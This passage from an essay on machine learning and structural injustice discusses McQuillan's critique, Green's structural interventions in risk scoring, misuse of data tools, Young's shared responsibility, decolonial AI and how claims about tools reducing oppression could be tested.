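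McQuillan goes further in *Resisting AI* (2022), arguing that AI damages society in ways that "can't be fixed". The book, as quoted in a review by George, calls AI an "epistemic power grab that conceals politics and ideology". McQuillan fears "AI states of exception", in which automated decisions would put people outside ordinary protections. In an essay excerpted in e-flux Conversations' *Towards an Anti-Fascist AI*, McQuillan argues that the usual remedies are all inadequate. For example, removing bias from datasets leaves the core of AI untouched, and fairness laws are based on the assumption that society is already a level playing field.

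Reviewers disagree about how well McQuillan supports this. Cabello Fernández-Delgado calls the book intellectually rigorous. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023), in a review also titled *Resisting AI*, think it raises important concerns but lacks the detailed technical analysis its claims need. This analysis matters because whether a model reproduces past patterns depends on what it predicts and how people use the prediction.

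The patrol model does harm because the police act on its predictions and then train it on the results. A survey of residents would give it data that doesn't depend on where the patrols went. The model that searched Santa Clara County's deeds has no such feedback loop, because it looks for clauses that people wrote decades ago, and finding one doesn't make another more likely. Machine learning is therefore most open to this objection when an institution uses it to predict what individuals will do and treats them accordingly.

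The complaint about lost context applies to any count. Wells-Barnett dealt with this by printing names and places as well as totals. She also told some of the stories at length, including that of an Arkansas farmer whom a mob killed along with his wife and their 13-year-old son. Seven months later the county sheriff confirmed in a letter that nobody had been arrested. Activists who record feminicides do something similar. This takes far more work than counting, and a classifier can't do that part.

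McQuillan doesn't reject every possible form of AI either. The book proposes people's councils that would restructure AI around mutual aid, and the essay calls for putting the perspective of marginalised groups at the core of AI practice. Projects such as Te Hiku's, where the community already decides, may be closer to these proposals than the book's title suggests.

### Fairer scores or shorter detention

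Critics also worry that a fairer tool can make an unjust institution look respectable, and that building it can displace a reform that would have done more good.

According to Weinberg's survey, Ben Green thinks COMPAS, which produces risk scores for American courts, favours imprisonment because researchers have measured its effects in a form that suits machine learning, but have not done the same for many of the alternatives. Green and Lily Hu add that a prominent score for the risk of reoffending may lead judges to see detention as the main purpose of a sentence. Other critics in the survey argue that the debate over fair scores crowds out reforms such as ending cash bail and shortening sentences.

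Green calls his own remedy a structural intervention. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* explains this as changing what happens to people as a result of a prediction, for example by reducing time in prison and providing more social services. Suppose a score wrongly marks 150 Black and 50 white defendants as dangerous each year, and the court holds each of them for 30 days. The table compares two remedies using these invented figures.

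| | Days lost by Black defendants | Days lost by white defendants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Same number of errors in each group (100) | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Original errors, but a three-day limit | 450 | 150 | 600 |

Equalising the errors removes the disparity without reducing the total harm. Under the three-day limit, Black defendants still lose three times as many days as white defendants, but far fewer than they would under equal errors. A court could do both, but the danger is that it will only equalise the errors and then call the system fair.

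Madaio and colleagues describe a similar history in American school testing. For about sixty years, researchers have checked whether the questions in tests such as the SAT, which many universities use for admissions, work equally well for different groups. This helped, because older tests assumed that students knew about polo and regattas. But mainstream researchers gave much less attention to what "ability" means and whether anyone should predict it.

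It is harder to show that a technical project *caused* the neglect of a political one, because one would have to know what the same people would otherwise have done with their time and money. A computer scientist who gives up on fair risk scores may work on advertising instead of campaigning against cash bail. Some technical projects have also clearly contributed to political efforts, including the audit of Uber's fares and the search of Chicago's police complaints.

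The best response to Green is to choose a tool's purpose with the reform in mind. A team that studies bail could use its data to estimate how many days of detention each proposed rule would save, and publish the results before the legislature votes. If a court will accept only a fairer score, the team can at least say publicly what the score leaves unchanged. Green's objection is much stronger against a project whose sponsor forbids such statements.

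### When someone else takes over the tool

A tool can also serve the people it was meant to restrain. The tenants' union has a list of households that complained about heating. A lawyer would use it to find clients, but a landlord could use it to turn down applicants who have complained. A more accurate list would work better for both of them.

Even the idea of fairness can be used to defend a practice that activists oppose. Weinberg describes how civil rights and feminist activists in the United States objected to insurers' practice of setting prices by risk group. Insurers responded by promoting "actuarial fairness", a supposedly technical and apolitical standard. The public argument shifted from whether insurers should classify people this way at all to whether the predictions were accurate. In the 1970s, credit-scoring companies used a similar appeal to statistical objectivity to prevent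 a law that would have banned their scores.

Public and private funders also have their own aims. A joint programme of the US National Science Foundation and Amazon paid for Weinberg's survey. In their call for proposals, the funders took AI's benefits for granted and sought to encourage its wide acceptance. Weinberg used the money to criticise that way of thinking, and explained the conflict in the paper. A sponsor's aims therefore don't fully determine the result, although a sponsor can decline to fund the next paper.

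Mitra lists capture by military and business interests among the harms that researchers on search engines should study. Te Hiku's ownership arrangements, licences and local servers offer some protection against such capture. Designers can also make a tool less useful to people who would misuse it. The union could publish the number of complaints for each large building and delete tenants' names once their cases are over. Prospective tenants would still learn which buildings to avoid, but landlords would learn little about any applicant.

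The risk of a tool being turned against its users varies greatly. Someone who wanted to misuse a register of covenants from 1940 would gain almost nothing, but drivers' trip records and a system that recognises faces at protests are far more dangerous. Designers should not build a tool when nobody can prevent its harmful use and that use would outweigh the intended one. Marginalised people can also take over their opponents' records, as Wells-Barnett's pamphlet shows.

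### Responsibility without blame

If nearly everyone helps to maintain the structure, it can seem that nobody in particular has to change it. Much of Young's later work addresses this problem. We usually hold people responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew what they were doing. Lin and Chen explain that AI makes both conditions hard to meet, because many people contribute to a system, they use components that others have made, and even the engineers may be unable to explain its output.

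Young therefore proposed a second kind of responsibility, the social connection model, for cases where blame doesn't fit. People who take part in the processes that produce an injustice share a responsibility to change them, which they can meet only by acting together. Himmelreich and Lim use an everyday example to separate responsibility from blame. If you accidentally spill water on a friend's laptop, you may not deserve blame, but you should still pay for the repair.

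Lin and Chen conclude that responsibility for biased AI extends from chief executives and governments to ordinary users. Young thought people's duties differ according to their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others, which makes this broad responsibility specific enough to be useful. In tenant screening, the managers of the screening company have the most power over the software. Landlords benefit from it, so they are able to give something up. Tenants have the strongest interest in change and know the most about the software's effects, and they can act together through a union. A single programmer at the company may be able to do little more than raise the problem with colleagues and refuse to hide it.

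According to Lin and Chen, Martha Nussbaum questions Young's refusal to assign blame, and Anne Schwenkenbecher thinks the idea of shared responsibility is not specific enough. McKeown's distinction between kinds of injustice helps to answer Nussbaum. If a company knows that its scores shut out people it could safely accept, and it could easily change the scores, it deserves blame in the usual sense. *The Benchmark Trap* applies this standard to the tests that AI developers use to compare models. It classes the injustices these tests involve as avoidable, so those with the power to change the tests are morally responsible for doing so.

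These philosophers also want technical work to have a different goal. Kasirzadeh (2022) argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* that the current scope of research on fair algorithms does not accommodate structural injustice, and proposes a broader "responsible algorithmic fairness". Lin and Chen's goal is a more just social structure, which equal performance across groups may not be enough to bring about. In some areas, not using AI may be the best contribution.

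Designers can't step outside the social structure, but neither can lawyers, nurses or critics. On Young's view, all of them have a duty to help change the structure because they are part of it.

### Local technology and reforms that shift power

The structural objection is weakest where a community has changed what a tool is made from and who runs it. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, provide a theory for such projects. They use the term "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and compare technology companies to the capitals of empires, with users and civil society at the edges. They describe three views of what it would mean to undo these patterns:

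- Decentring: a people stops imitating the West and puts its own knowledge first. The Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, for example, wanted to end the dominance of English in teaching.
- Adding and including: people go on using existing knowledge but make room for other approaches, including ones that suit a particular place.
- Engagement: scientists examine their work from the margins and ask whom it serves and whom it leaves out.

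Te Hiku's own speech test, which favours the pronunciation of elders, fits the first view, while Masakhane's use of standard translation methods for African languages fits the second. Local adaptation makes a tool less dependent on the social structure, because local people supply the data and decide what counts as a good result. Some dependence remains, since both groups still use hardware and software from large companies.

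Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, which divides the world into centres and edges, can reduce people's lives to "West and the rest" and can tempt scholars to speak for the oppressed. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and so wrote from one of the centres they describe. The three offer the theory as a way to foresee harm and propose, among other things, that people at the centre should learn from people at the edges.

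To tell which reforms are worth having, the French philosopher André Gorz distinguished in the 1960s between reforms that fit within the existing system and "non-reformist" reforms, which start from what people need and change who holds power. Non-reformist reforms leave people better able to win further reforms.

By this standard, redacting a covenant achieves little, although the historical register that comes with it may support later claims. Better loan terms can help borrowers a great deal without giving them any say over the next loan. Colorado's ride-hailing law gives drivers figures that they can use in their next campaign. German works councils come closest to what Gorz wanted, because they can block a monitoring system and negotiate about it. The standard doesn't settle every choice, since borrowers who need money this month may reasonably prefer a better loan to a say in how loans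 are made.

Erik Olin Wright, whose three tasks for social science Mitra adopts, also distinguished strategies for moving to a better society. A ruptural strategy breaks existing institutions and builds new ones, which no machine-learning project is likely to do. An interstitial strategy builds alternatives in the gaps between those institutions, as Masakhane's volunteers do. A symbiotic strategy works through the institutions by offering them something useful. For instance, Santa Clara County needed a cheap way to obey a new law, and the work also gave historians of segregation a register.

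Projects in the gaps often stay small, and powerful institutions may tolerate them only because they are small. Projects that work with an institution grow faster but are easier for it to absorb. Combining the two strategies is probably safer. AymurAI, for example, runs inside courts, but a feminist organisation outside them developed it and can publish its error rates. The platform proposed in *Information Access of the Oppressed* would be another project in the gaps, and the paper explicitly offers no "miracle-cures" for authoritarianism.

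### What would count against each side

People who believe that no machine-learning tool can reduce oppression should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. One example could be a community that ran a tool for ten years, saw its members' conditions improve more than those of similar people without the tool, and kept those gains after a change of government or funder. A single well-documented case of this kind would refute the claim. Critics could fairly object that the change was not genuine only if they had said beforehand what genuine change would look like.

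Designers' belief that their tools reduce oppression would also be undermined if conditions improved just as much where nobody used the tool, or if the gains disappeared within a year or two. Designers should check, too, whether an institution has taken back the gains elsewhere. If a landlord accepts a corrected screening score but doubles the deposit, applicants like Sandy are no better off, and an audit of the score would not reveal this.

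The claim that institutions absorb tools unless control and conditions change is the easiest to test. Researchers could follow 80 new projects for five years, recording at the start whether the affected people could stop or change the tool, and during the project whether a relevant law, budget or rule changed. If the claim is right, lasting improvements should be concentrated among projects where both happened. If tools controlled solely by landlords and police departments did equally well, the claim would be wrong, and much of the effort to share control would be hard to justify on these grounds.

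Researchers would have to record who controlled each project before they knew its results, because otherwise they might classify a project as community-controlled just because it succeeded. They would also need to compare each community with a similar one that campaigned without a tool, because well-organised communities are more likely both to gain control of their software and to win better conditions without it.
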